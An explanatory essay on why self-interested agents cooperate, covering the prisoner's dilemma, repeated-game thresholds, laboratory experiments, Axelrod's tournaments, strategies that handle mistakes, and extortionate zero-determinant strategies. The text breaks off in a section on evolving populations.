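# Cooperation as instrumentally rational: repeated games, reputation, retaliation and acausal punishment

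## The prisoner's dilemma and two kinds of reason to cooperate

In game theory, to cooperate is to make a choice that leaves another party better off, usually at some sacrifice or risk to oneself. People often cooperate because they care about the other party. But an agent that cares only about its own goals may also do best by cooperating. Philosophers call such cooperation *instrumentally rational*, meaning that it is the best available means to ends the agent already has. Economists, biologists and philosophers have written extensively about when this is so. Much of their work starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which cooperating looks like a clear mistake for such an agent.

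### The game and its payoffs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with a story about Tanya and Cinque, who sit in separate cells after a bank robbery. A prosecutor offers each of them the same deal. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor has to settle for token sentences on a firearms charge. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess.

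Staying silent counts as cooperating (with the other suspect, not with the prosecutor) and confessing counts as defecting. With numbers in place of sentences, where a higher number is better and the row player's payoff comes first, the game looks like this:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label each payoff with a letter. T, the temptation to defect on a cooperator, is 5. R, the reward for mutual cooperation, is 3. P, the punishment for mutual defection, is 1, and S, the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector, is 0. Any game in which T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Some writers also require R to be at least the average of T and S. Here that average is 2.5, so two players who took turns exploiting each other would do worse than two who always cooperated. This matters when the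 same players meet more than once.

The same structure can arise in trades that involve no crime. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, Bill's cap is blue and Rose's is red, but each likes the other's colour better. Each must decide whether to hand over their cap. Both prefer a swap to no swap, but each does best by keeping their own cap and receiving the other's. Any trade has this structure if the parties send their goods at the same time and nobody enforces the deal.

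The players also don't have to be selfish in the ordinary sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, many theorists define an agent's utility as whatever its behaviour suggests it is acting to make more probable, so the theory can cover bees, firms and countries as well as people. Two charities with different causes can face a prisoner's dilemma if each would gain by outbidding the other for the same donors but both would lose if they bid against each other. The 5, 3, 1 and 0 measure how well each outcome serves the player's own goals, generous or not, but they leave out any concern for the other player, which is an important omission.

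### Why defection wins in a single round

If the other player cooperates, defecting brings 5 and cooperating brings 3. If the other player defects, defecting brings 1 and cooperating brings 0. Defection is better in both cases, so game theorists say that it *dominates* cooperation. A player needs to know only her own payoffs to see this. If she thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, she expects to get 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, more by defecting than by cooperating. This is always at least 1, so no belief about the other player makes cooperation the better choice. The calculation assumes that p stays the same whichever way she chooses.

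Since the other player can reason in the same way, both defect and both get 1 where they could have had 3.

Mutual defection is also the game's only *equilibrium*, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, suggest checking for one by imagining that all the players announce their strategies at once and asking whether anybody would want to reconsider. If both players had announced cooperation, each would want to switch, since switching alone turns 3 into 5. If one had announced cooperation and the other defection, the cooperator would want to switch and get 1 instead of 0. If both had announced defection, neither would gain by switching. An outcome that passes this test is stable, but not necessarily good. Holt and Roth also describe an equilibrium as an agreement that needs no outside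 enforcement, because each party does best by keeping it as long as the others do. A promise between two prisoners to stay silent doesn't meet that description, because each would do better by breaking it even if the other kept it.

Holt and Roth give the example of US federal appellate judges, who could get an advantage by hiring law clerks slightly before their competitors did. Hiring crept earlier until judges were making offers to students two years ahead, based only on first-year grades. Both judges and students disliked this. The judges eventually adopted a year-long moratorium, but Holt and Roth predicted that further changes would be necessary because each judge still had the same incentive to hire before the others.

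A common reply to the argument for defection is to ask what would happen if everybody reasoned like that. Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, recalls that when his mother asked him this question, he would silently answer that he was not everybody. It would be bad if everyone defected, but one player's defection does not make everyone else defect. Binmore thinks the analysis of the game is trivial and is more curious about why so many scholars resist it. He seems right, provided that the two players' choices are independent.

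That proviso is one of several. Tilley (1999), in *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists*, lists the assumptions behind the standard game: the players meet once, choose simultaneously, cannot communicate or make binding agreements, and make their choices independently of each other. The case for defection is very strong when all of these assumptions hold, but outside textbooks they often don't all hold.

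### The experiment at RAND

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher first put such a game to players in January 1950 at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California that worked on military strategy. Two colleagues played it a hundred times in a row for pennies. In each round, mutual cooperation paid half a cent to one player and a full cent to the other, while mutual defection paid nothing and half a cent. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, reports that the players earned $0.40 and $0.65 in total. Constant defection, the equilibrium prediction, would have earned them $0.00 and $0.50, and constant cooperation would have earned them $0.50 and $1.00.

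Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* reports that one player cooperated 68% of the time and the other 78%. The player with the worse payoffs occasionally defected out of annoyance at the gap, and the other would respond by defecting on the next move. Both wrote comments as they played, and the better-paid player called the other "the stinker" after one such defection.

Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence that people do not in general play equilibrium strategies, and Flood (1958), in *Some Experimental Games*, suggested adding a "split-the-difference principle" to the theory. John Nash read a draft and disagreed. In a comment that Roth reprints, he objected that the experiment amounted to "one large multimove game" rather than a hundred separate ones. A strategy in the large game specifies how to respond to what the other player has done so far. Players can therefore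 reward and punish each other, and a defection that gains 2 points now may lose more than that later. Nash proposed rotating the partners and telling nobody what the others had chosen until the end. The rounds would then no longer interact, and he expected quite different results.

One pair of players is weak evidence about people in general, although Roth notes that experimenters have since found the same moderate level of cooperation many times. Nash's objection does not depend on these findings. A self-interested player has reasons to cooperate over a hundred rounds with the same partner that are absent in a single round, so behaviour in the repeated game cannot show what is rational in a game played once.

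### Two reasons for the same behaviour

A list of moves does not show why the players made them. They might have cooperated because it was in their interest or because they thought it only fair between colleagues, and the list could be the same in either case.

Ana and Ben share the job of watering a neighbour's garden while she is away. Ana does it because she wants the neighbour to water her tomatoes when she goes away in August. Ben does it because he likes the neighbour and would hate her to come home to a dead garden. Ana's cooperation is *instrumental* because it serves her other goals. Ben's is *intrinsic* because he values the neighbour's good for itself. It would also be intrinsic if he valued fairness, or cooperation as such. Ana and Ben do the same work, so an observer couldn't tell their motives apart. But if the neighbour called to say that she had sold the house and would be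 gone before August, Ana would lose her reason to water the garden and Ben would still have his.

Real motives don't always fit neatly into these two kinds. SIUE's *Behavioral game theory*, a set of university notes, describes people as acting from both real concern for others and a wish to avoid guilt, and it is not obvious whether the wish to avoid guilt is intrinsic or instrumental. Intrinsic motives can also be conditional. Gintis (2005) adds several "other-regarding" preferences to the standard economic model of a person, including inequality aversion (a dislike of unequal outcomes) and strong reciprocity (a readiness to cooperate with those who cooperate and to punish those who don't, even at a loss that will never be recovered). A strong reciprocator stops cooperating with a cheat because of how the cheat behaved, not because cooperation no longer benefits her.

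### What caring does to the payoffs

An agent who cares enough about the other player is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose she values each point the other player gets at w points of her own, where w = 0 is complete indifference and w = 1 is equal concern. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3 + 3w to her, and mutual defection is worth 1 + w. Defecting on a cooperator is still worth 5, because the other player gets nothing, and cooperating with a defector is worth 5w.

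Against a cooperator, she values cooperating at 3 + 3w and defecting at 5, so she prefers to cooperate when w is above 2/3. Against a defector, she values cooperating at 5w and defecting at 1 + w, so she prefers to cooperate when w is above 1/4.

| Weight on the other's payoff (w) | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Defect | Defect |
| Between 1/4 and 2/3 | Defect | Cooperate |
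| Above 2/3 | Cooperate | Cooperate |

With only a little sympathy, she therefore still does best by defecting. With a moderate amount, her best choice depends on what she expects the other player to do. Above 2/3, cooperation dominates because she prefers its outcome whatever he does, so she no longer faces a dilemma. If he doesn't care about her, he still does best by defecting. She then gets 0 of the original points and he gets 5, but cooperating was still her best choice given how much she cares about him.

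How much players must care about each other to cooperate depends on the game. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) measures this by adding a multiple of everyone's total payoff to each player's own and finding the smallest multiple that makes the best joint outcome an equilibrium. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the multiple is 2, which is equivalent to caring about the other player 2/3 as much as oneself, as above. In a two-player game where cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, the multiple is c/(b − c). If cooperating costs one point and gives the other player ten, the multiple is 1/9, so each player needs to care about the other only a tenth as much as about herself. For some other games, including the paper's version of the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource, no finite multiple is enough.

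Caring about the other player can even bring the dilemma back. Tilley imagines two players who each give a weight of 0.45 to their own money and 0.55 to the other's. Each can take or give. If both take, each gets $20. If one takes and the other gives, the taker gets $40 and the giver nothing. If both give, each gets $19. Against a taker, giving is worth 0.55 × 40 = 22 and taking is worth 20. Against a giver, giving is worth 19 and taking is worth 0.45 × 40 = 18. So both give and get $19 each, though both would have preferred $20 each. The dilemma disappears if the weights are exactly equal, because two players who rank every outcome alike cannot be in a prisoner's dilemma. Tilley doubts that many real people have preferences so finely balanced, and he concludes that there are plenty of prisoner's dilemmas in the world despite people's altruism.

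### Three ways cooperation can pay

An agent with w = 0 needs some other reason to cooperate, and the one-shot game rules out the likely ones by assumption. Courts and contracts can supply a reason by changing the payoffs from outside. Without an enforcer, there are three ways a self-interested agent may still gain from cooperating.

One is the same partner's future response. If the two will meet again, the partner can return a favour or a betrayal, as the better-paid player at RAND did. Biologists and economists call cooperation for this reason *direct reciprocity*.

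Another reason to cooperate is *indirect reciprocity*, in which third parties learn how an agent has behaved and treat it accordingly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Economic Games* describes experiments with a public goods game, in which each member of a group decides whether to pay into a common fund that benefits all. When the experimenters alternated this game with one in which a good reputation was essential, players stopped free-riding and cooperation became stable.

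The remaining route to cooperation is correlation or prediction. Rossetti and Hilbe (2024) trace the gloomy result of the one-shot game to the fact that the players choose independently. If the other player reasons as the agent does, or can predict what the agent will do, then the p in the earlier calculation may differ with the agent's choice, and it is no longer clear that defecting is worth more. Philosophers disagree, however, about whether such a correlation gives anyone a reason to act.

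Ana's only reason to water the garden was the prospect of August. If the other neighbours had been watching, she might have kept watering it after the phone call so that they would help her later. Whether an agent like her cooperates depends on her situation, which can change while her goals stay the same. Under what conditions does each route to cooperation work, and what does the agent do when those conditions no longer hold?

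## How repeated play makes cooperation pay

Nash's point about the RAND game was that a defection can gain 2 points now and lose more than that later. Whether the later loss is larger depends on how likely the two players are to meet again and how much they care about what happens then. Game theorists express both with a single number, δ (delta). It can stand for the probability that another round follows the current one, which fell to zero when Ana's neighbour sold her house. It can also stand for the weight a player gives to a point in the next round compared with a point now. The arithmetic is the same either way. If both apply, the two numbers multiply, so a 90% chance of another round and a weight of 0.8 on that round make δ equal to 0.72.

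If δ is the chance of another round, a player can expect δ/(1 − δ) more rounds after the current one. That is one more round at δ = 0.5, three at δ = 0.75 and nine at δ = 0.9.

### The threshold for grim trigger

*Grim trigger* is a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Suppose a player knows that her partner is using it. If she always cooperates, she gets 3 in every round. If she defects, she gets 5 in that round, but her partner will defect in every later round. Her best reply is then to keep defecting, which gets her 1 a round.

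Defecting therefore gains her 2 points (T − R) once and loses her 2 points (R − P) in every later round. She breaks even if she expects exactly one later round, and does better to cooperate if she expects more. So cooperating is at least as good as defecting when δ is at least 0.5.

For other payoffs, cooperation pays when

(T − R) ≤ (R − P) × δ/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

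With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4. If the payoff for mutual cooperation were 4 instead of 3, the threshold would fall to 1/4, because a player would gain less by defecting and lose more afterwards.

She can't improve on this by cooperating for a while and defecting later. As long as nobody has defected, she faces the same choice in round ten as in round one, so if defecting doesn't benefit her now, it won't later. Her partner's threat is also credible, because once both expect permanent defection, each does best to defect. Game theorists call an equilibrium *subgame perfect* if following it is in each player's interest after every possible sequence of moves. Two players using grim trigger are in such an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.5.

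### Why tit for tat needs a longer future

*Tit for tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. If the other player returns to cooperating after a defection, it punishes her only once. A self-interested player can exploit this by defecting for a payoff of 5, cooperating during the retaliation for a payoff of 0, and then repeating the cycle.

In each pair of rounds, alternating like this earns her 5 and then 0, while cooperating earns her 3 both times, worth 3 + 3δ in total. Cooperation is at least as good when 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, or when δ is at least 2/3. The general threshold is (T − R)/(R − S). For tit for tat to sustain cooperation, δ must also meet the grim trigger threshold, because a player could instead defect for ever.

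The table shows her expected total against a partner who plays tit for tat.

| Her plan | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 7.5 | 12 |
| Always defect | 6.5 | 8 |
| Alternate, starting with defection | 7.8 | 11.4 |

At δ = 0.6, grim trigger would keep her honest and tit for tat would not.

Tit for tat also has a credibility problem. Suppose both players use it and one of them defects once. If the other retaliates, the two will take turns exploiting each other, and the retaliator will get 5, 0, 5, 0, and so on. If she overlooks the defection, she will get 3 in every round, which she prefers when δ is above 2/3. So, except at exactly 2/3, whenever δ is high enough for tit for tat to deter a defection, a player would do better not to carry out the punishment.

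### The folk theorem

Players can use the threat of punishment to sustain many arrangements besides mutual cooperation, and the *folk theorem* describes how many. It got its name because game theorists knew a version of it in the 1950s, before anyone had published one. In 1971 James Friedman published a proof for arrangements that give every player more than an equilibrium of the one-shot game does. Players keep to such an arrangement because, if anyone deviates, they all fall back on that equilibrium.

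*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) extended the result to any payoffs that are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are *feasible* if some mixture of the one-shot game's outcomes produces them on average. They are *individually rational* if each player gets at least as much as she could secure when the others played to minimize her payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who always defects gets at least 1 a round whatever her partner does. So by the theorem, any feasible pair of average payoffs in which both players get more than 1 results from some equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1.

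The theorem assumes that there is no known last round, since a known ending can undo cooperation. The basic version also assumes that the players see each other's moves. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) extends the theorem to players who see only a public result of everyone's moves. Its central condition is that the public results must let players tell one player's deviation from another's. Two business partners who see only their joint profits may not meet this condition, because profits might fall in the same way whichever partner slacked.

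Self-interest may still not lead to cooperation, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, however high δ is. If a player's partner will defect in every round, cooperating gets her 0 instead of 1 in that round and doesn't change what the partner does later.

Very unequal bargains can also be equilibria. Suppose Row and Column both cooperate in odd rounds, but in even rounds Row defects while Column cooperates. Row averages 4 a round and Column averages 1.5. If either departs from the pattern, both defect from then on. At δ = 0.9, Column still does best by keeping to the pattern. Defecting is most tempting for her in an odd round, when she would get 5 and then 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 14, but keeping to the pattern gives her about 15.8. Row also does better by keeping to it.

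The theorem shows that self-interested players can cooperate, but it doesn't predict that they will. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) quotes Fudenberg and Maskin, who later called the theory "somewhat disappointing" because it makes no sharp predictions. Other theorists have tried to narrow the range of possible outcomes by asking which strategies would survive evolution or learning. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette, their answers vary with the details of the model, and in at least one model only permanent defection survives.

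### Not knowing what the partner will do

The threshold of 0.5 assumed that the player knew her partner was using grim trigger. Usually she will have to guess. Suppose she thinks that he plays grim trigger with probability q and otherwise always defects, and that she is choosing between the same two strategies. At δ = 0.75, her expected totals are:

| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
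|---|---|---|
| **She plays grim trigger** | 12 | 3 |
| **She always defects** | 8 | 4 |

If he is a grim trigger player, cooperating gains her 4 points. If he always defects, it loses her 1 point, because he exploits her once before she starts defecting too. She should cooperate if 4q is at least 1 − q, or equivalently if q is at least 20%.

At δ = 0.5, the corresponding totals are 6 and 1 for grim trigger, and 6 and 2 for always defecting. She now gains nothing by cooperating with a grim trigger player and still loses 1 point against a defector. If she is certain that her partner plays grim trigger, she does equally well either way, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. But any doubt about her partner makes defection the better choice.

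The probability she needs falls quickly as δ rises above the threshold, from 50% at δ = 0.6 to about 6% at δ = 0.9. Game theorists call cooperation *risk dominant* when it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other player is equally likely to use either strategy. With these payoffs, that requires a δ of at least 0.6.

The sucker's payoff S matters, although it doesn't appear in the formula for grim trigger. If S were −15 instead of 0, the threshold would still be 0.5. But at δ = 0.75, a player would lose 16 points by cooperating with a defector and would need to be 80% sure that her partner would cooperate.

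### What players do in the laboratory

Experimenters can't run a game for ever, but they can avoid a known last round by ending the game at random. After each round, the game continues with probability δ, and the players know this. Economists still call such games "infinitely repeated".

Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced this method in 1978, and early results were discouraging. In their first study, the share of players who cooperated in the opening round rose from 19% when δ was about 0.1 to 36% when it was about 0.9. In a later study, it rose from 18% to 37% as δ went up to 0.5, but fell to 29% when δ was about 0.9. Roth concluded that the evidence was equivocal. However, the experiments had weaknesses, because participants played against a programmed strategy instead of each other and their pay was not proportional to the points they earned.

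*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) reports a better test, with 390 undergraduates at UCLA. They played anonymously on computers for cash and never met the same partner in more than one repeated game. In half of the sessions, a participant rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game would continue. The probability of continuing, δ, was 0, 1/2 or 3/4. After some practice, players cooperated about 9% of the time at δ = 0, 27% at δ = 1/2 and 37% at δ = 3/4.

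A higher δ also makes the game longer on average, so players might have been responding to length alone. To check this, Dal Bó ran the other sessions with a fixed, known number of rounds equal to the average length of the random games. In the first round, 46% of players cooperated when δ was 3/4, compared with 35% when they knew there would be exactly four rounds. The open-ended future therefore increased cooperation even when the average length was the same.

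Dal Bó also tested the threshold using two sets of payoffs, both with T = 100 and S = 10. In the first set, R was 65 and P was 35, so the grim trigger threshold was 35/65, or about 0.54. In the second, R was 75 and P was 45, so the threshold was 25/55, or about 0.45. At δ = 1/2, mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium with the second set but not with the first. Both players cooperated in 19% of rounds with the second set and in 3% with the first. This is good evidence that the threshold matters, because the two games look so similar. But 19% is still low, probably because, by the calculation about beliefs, a player with the second set of payoffs would have needed to be 87.5% sure that her partner was playing grim trigger.

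Dal Bó and Fréchette studied this gap between what is possible and what players do more closely. They had 266 students at New York University play between 23 and 77 repeated games each, with a new random partner for each game. T was 50, P was 25 and S was 12 throughout, while R and δ varied between groups. The table compares how sure a player needed to be of her partner with how often players cooperated in the opening round, averaged over all their games.

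| δ | R | Chance of grim trigger needed | Opening-round cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | No chance is enough | 10% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 81% | 26% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 72% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 38% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 27% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 16% | 85% |

Except in the second and third rows, cooperation was more common when players needed less confidence in their partners. The differences grew as players gained experience. Where cooperation was not an equilibrium, it fell from 29% in games that started in the first ten rounds of a session to under 6% in games that started in rounds 111 to 120. Over the same period, it fell from 31% to 22% where it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, and rose from 47% to 71% where it was risk dominant. Even where it was risk dominant, cooperation ended lower than it began in three of the nine sessions.

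These participants were students at a single university. In their survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016, published in a journal in 2018), Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants and more than 157,000 choices. Nearly three quarters of the participants came from papers that one or both of them had co-written, but they report that the main results also hold in other researchers' data.

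The pooled data help explain the disappointing results of early experiments, in which each participant played only one repeated game per condition. People apparently have to learn the value of a long future by playing several games. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that, with the payoffs Roth and Murnighan used, raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 would have increased opening-round cooperation by about 14 percentage points in a player's first game, 39 points in the seventh and 61 points in the fifteenth.

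Players also learn about each other. A player was 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if her previous partner had done so, even though her new partner was probably someone else. A few early encounters could therefore lead two groups playing the same game to form different habits, especially if players start out close to the level of confidence in their partners at which cooperation becomes worthwhile.

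The survey supports the view that doubt about the partner matters. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, it was about as rare as in one-shot games. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo studied one group of 20 participants who played with payoffs equivalent to 5, 3, 1 and −15 at δ = 0.75. The participants cooperated very little, though δ was well above the grim trigger threshold. Even where cooperation was risk dominant, rates were high only when conditions made cooperating a very safe choice.

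The experiments also give some evidence about motives. Dreber and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, measured generosity by letting players divide money with a stranger who had no say. Generous players cooperated more than others in repeated games where cooperation was not an equilibrium. Where it was, generosity made no detectable difference, and most players said their main aim was to earn the most points in the long run. Reuben and Suetens had players make two choices, one that applied if the current round was the last and one that applied if it was not. Players cooperated more if the game might go on, and few returned a partner's cooperation in a final round. Most of the cooperation in these games seems to have been like Ana's and not like Ben's, though anonymous strangers playing for small sums may have less reason than neighbours to care about each other.

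Most players also made their cooperation conditional. The survey covers 17 sets of conditions in which researchers asked participants for their strategies or estimated them from their moves. In 15 of these, most participants used one of three strategies: always defecting, grim trigger or tit for tat. Few cooperated unconditionally. Tit for tat was popular even though a player who follows it may have to retaliate when she would do better not to.

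## Retaliation, mistakes and forgiveness

Tit for tat owes much of its fame to two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. He invited people to submit programs that played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then had the programs play each other. The calculations for grim trigger and tit for tat showed how to reply to a known strategy. Axelrod's entrants had a harder problem, because each had to choose one strategy to use with many partners without knowing how any of them would behave.

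### Axelrod's two tournaments

The first tournament had 14 entries. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of the field, each game lasted 200 rounds, and Axelrod ran the tournament five times to make the scores more reliable. Tit for tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, got the highest average score.

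Axelrod published the results and invited new entries. He received 62, which made a field of 63 with the random program. Entrants no longer knew how long a game would last. Under the rules, each move had a 0.346% chance of being the last, but Axelrod drew five game lengths in advance, averaging 151 moves, and used the same five for every pair. Rapoport submitted tit for tat again and won again.

Tit for tat won both tournaments without ever outscoring a partner. It defects only after its partner has defected, so it finishes each game either level or exactly 5 points behind. It won because both sides usually scored well in its games, while more aggressive programs often lowered each other's scores.

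Axelrod credited this success to four properties. Tit for tat is *nice*, meaning it is never the first to defect. It is *retaliatory*, so a partner can't gain for long by exploiting it. It is *forgiving*, because it cooperates again as soon as its partner does. And it is *clear*, so a partner can notice that it copies moves and see that the best reply is to keep cooperating.

The scores support some of these more directly than others. Axelrod (2000) reports in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* that niceness was the best single predictor of a program's score. Two nice programs each get 3 points in every round. In the second tournament, 39 of the 62 entries were nice, so each nice entry got 3 points a round in about 60% of its games.

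The evidence for forgiveness comes mainly from the results of grim trigger, which is nice but retaliates as harshly as possible. It came 7th of 14 in the first tournament and 52nd of 62 in the second, the lowest of any nice entry. Some programs defected occasionally to test whether they would be punished. Tit for tat punished them once and went back to cooperating. Grim trigger never cooperated again, and eventually the other program stopped cooperating too, leaving both with 1 point a round. Axelrod notes that grim trigger could not announce its threat in advance, so a partner could discover it only after triggering the permanent retaliation.

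### How much the result depends on the entrants

A strategy's score depends on the strategies it meets. In a field of unconditional cooperators, a program that always defected would win easily. The second tournament was unusually favorable to tit for tat, because entrants knew it had won the first and many designed their programs to cooperate with it.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original entries running again from the surviving code and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the repeats and Otto Borufsen's program won 31%, so Axelrod's single run could easily have had a different winner. Borufsen's program plays much like tit for tat but can break out of a run of mutual or alternating defections. Every 25 moves it also checks whether its partner seems random or mostly hostile,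 and if so, it starts defecting.

Knight and colleagues then added strategies that researchers had developed since. Tit for tat still did well when the original entries made up most of the field, winning 85% of the tournaments with one newcomer, 61% with three and 75% with four. But in a field of 272 strategies, the best of the original entries was Borufsen's program, in 16th place, and tit for tat ranked lower.

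*Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) describes strategies that were trained against more than 170 opponents rather than designed by hand. In the large tournament, 11 of the top 16 strategies were of this kind. The top strategies cooperated with each other and seem to have exploited weaker ones. Tit for tat can't exploit a partner that cooperates unconditionally, because it cooperates too and forgoes the extra 2 points a round it would get by defecting.

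Niceness and reciprocity therefore look like good advice for many different sets of opponents, but simplicity and a lack of envy do not. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well across all the settings.

### What mistakes do to tit for tat

In Axelrod's tournaments, every program's move was carried out correctly. In real dealings, a payment may get lost or somebody may misread a message. Tit for tat works badly when such mistakes happen.

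If one of two cooperating tit for tat players defects by mistake, the two then take turns defecting, as they would after a deliberate defection, until one of them makes another mistake. If the player who was about to defect cooperates instead, both go back to cooperating. If the player who was about to cooperate defects instead, both keep defecting until a further mistake starts them taking turns again.

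All these phases last equally long on average, because any mistake ends the current phase. Every second phase is a feud, and a feud is equally likely to be followed by mutual cooperation or mutual defection. So in the long run the players spend half their time feuding, a quarter both cooperating and a quarter both defecting. All four outcomes of the game are then equally common, and each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 a round, the same as if both tossed coins to choose their moves.

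Making mistakes rarer only delays the decline. If two players each make a mistake on 1% of their moves, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average.

When Knight and colleagues added mistakes at this rate to the second tournament, the share of cooperative moves fell from 75% to 65%. Borufsen's program came 10th, ahead of tit for tat. Knight and colleagues point out that the comparison is a little unfair, since many entrants would have planned for mistakes if the rules had mentioned them.

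### Two ways to recover

*Generous tit for tat* always returns cooperation but sometimes forgives a defection. A higher rate of forgiveness ends cycles of retaliation sooner, but if the rate is too high, other players can gain by defecting. The best rate is the highest one that still makes defection unprofitable.

Let g be the probability of forgiving a defection, and suppose the game is long enough that δ is close to 1. A partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating gets 5 when she defects and an expected 3g when she cooperates, because she then gets 3 if she is forgiven and 0 if she isn't. Steady cooperation would earn her 6 over the same two rounds, so alternating gains her nothing if 5 + 3g ≤ 6, or g ≤ 1/3. A partner who always defects averages 5g + (1 − g), or 1 + 4g, a round, which is no better than 3 if g ≤ 1/2. The first limit is stricter, so the best rate of forgiveness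 is 1/3. The limit is lower when the game is likely to be shorter. It is about 0.26 at δ = 0.9 and zero at δ = 2/3, where ordinary tit for tat only just deters alternation.

With g at 1/3, a mistaken defection leads to two retaliatory defections on average before one of the players lets it go.

In 1993, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed another remedy, called *win stay, lose shift*. A player who uses it repeats her last move if it earned her 5 or 3 and changes it if it earned her 1 or 0. Suppose two such players are cooperating and one defects by mistake. She gets 5 and defects again, while her partner gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1, so they return to cooperation two rounds after the mistake.

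Unlike tit for tat, this strategy also takes advantage of unconditional cooperators. If a player defects by mistake and her partner keeps cooperating, she keeps receiving a payoff of 5 and has no reason to change.

Win stay, lose shift is weak against constant defectors because it switches back to cooperation after each round of mutual defection and then gets 0. The defector's payoff alternates between 5 and 1, which averages 3, the same as steady cooperation would have earned. With these payoffs, the strategy therefore fails to deter defection at any δ below 1. It would deter defection in a long enough game if the payoff for mutual cooperation were 4.

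The table compares the four strategies. The first column of numbers is for games in which each move goes wrong 1% of the time, and the second is for games without mistakes.

| Strategy | Long-run average against its own kind | What a constant defector averages against it |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1.03 | 1 |
| Tit for tat | 2.25 | 1 |
| Generous tit for tat (g = 1/3) | 2.97 | 2.33 |
| Win stay, lose shift | 2.95 | 3 |

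Strategies that recover well from mistakes are also the ones defectors can exploit most. The best strategy depends on how common mistakes and defectors are.

### Using retaliation to extort

A player can also use retaliation to get more than an equal share. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) shows that she can make her surplus over the mutual defection payoff a fixed multiple of her partner's. She needs to remember only the previous round, and her partner can't change the ratio.

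For a multiple of 3, one such strategy has her cooperate with these probabilities:

| Last round | Chance that she cooperates next | Change in her cooperation | Her surplus minus 3 × his |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −2/13 | −4 |
| Only she cooperated | 1/2 | −1/2 | −13 |
| Only he cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column gives the change from her last move to her chance of cooperating next, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Her rate of cooperation can't rise or fall for ever, so over a long game these changes must average zero. Each number in the last column is 26 times the one beside it, so the last column must average zero too. Her average surplus is therefore three times his. Press and Dyson proved this using determinants, and they called the wider family *zero-determinant* strategies.

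If he always cooperates, she cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds. She then averages 41/11, or about 3.73, and he averages 21/11, or about 1.91, which is the most he can get. If he always defects, she soon stops cooperating and both get 1. He therefore gains by cooperating, although she gains three points for every point he gains.

Tit for tat belongs to the same family, with a multiple of 1. As the multiple grows, her best possible average approaches 4.33 and his falls towards 1, so he has less and less reason to cooperate.

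Her partner's best response depends on whether she might change her strategy. If he just adjusts to whatever earns him more, he will end up cooperating fully. If he understands what she is doing, his position is one Press and Dyson compare to that of the second player in an ultimatum game, who can accept the division the first player proposes or leave both with nothing. He can resist, lowering his own payoff, in the hope that she will settle for less. He gains nothing by resisting if she has fixed her strategy and is no longer paying attention.

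People do seem to resist extortion. Christian Hilbe and colleagues had volunteers play against extortionate and generous programs. The volunteers cooperated only half as often with the extortionate programs, and the generous ones earned more. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports the opposite result and suggests that the earlier volunteers may have had too little time to learn that giving in earned them more. The two results are compatible if people resist at first and give in once they see that resisting doesn't change how the program plays.

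### Generosity in evolving populations

Extortioners do badly against each other. If each insists on three times the other's surplus, both demands can be met only when both surpluses are zero, so they get 1 each. Extortion therefore becomes less profitable as it becomes more common.

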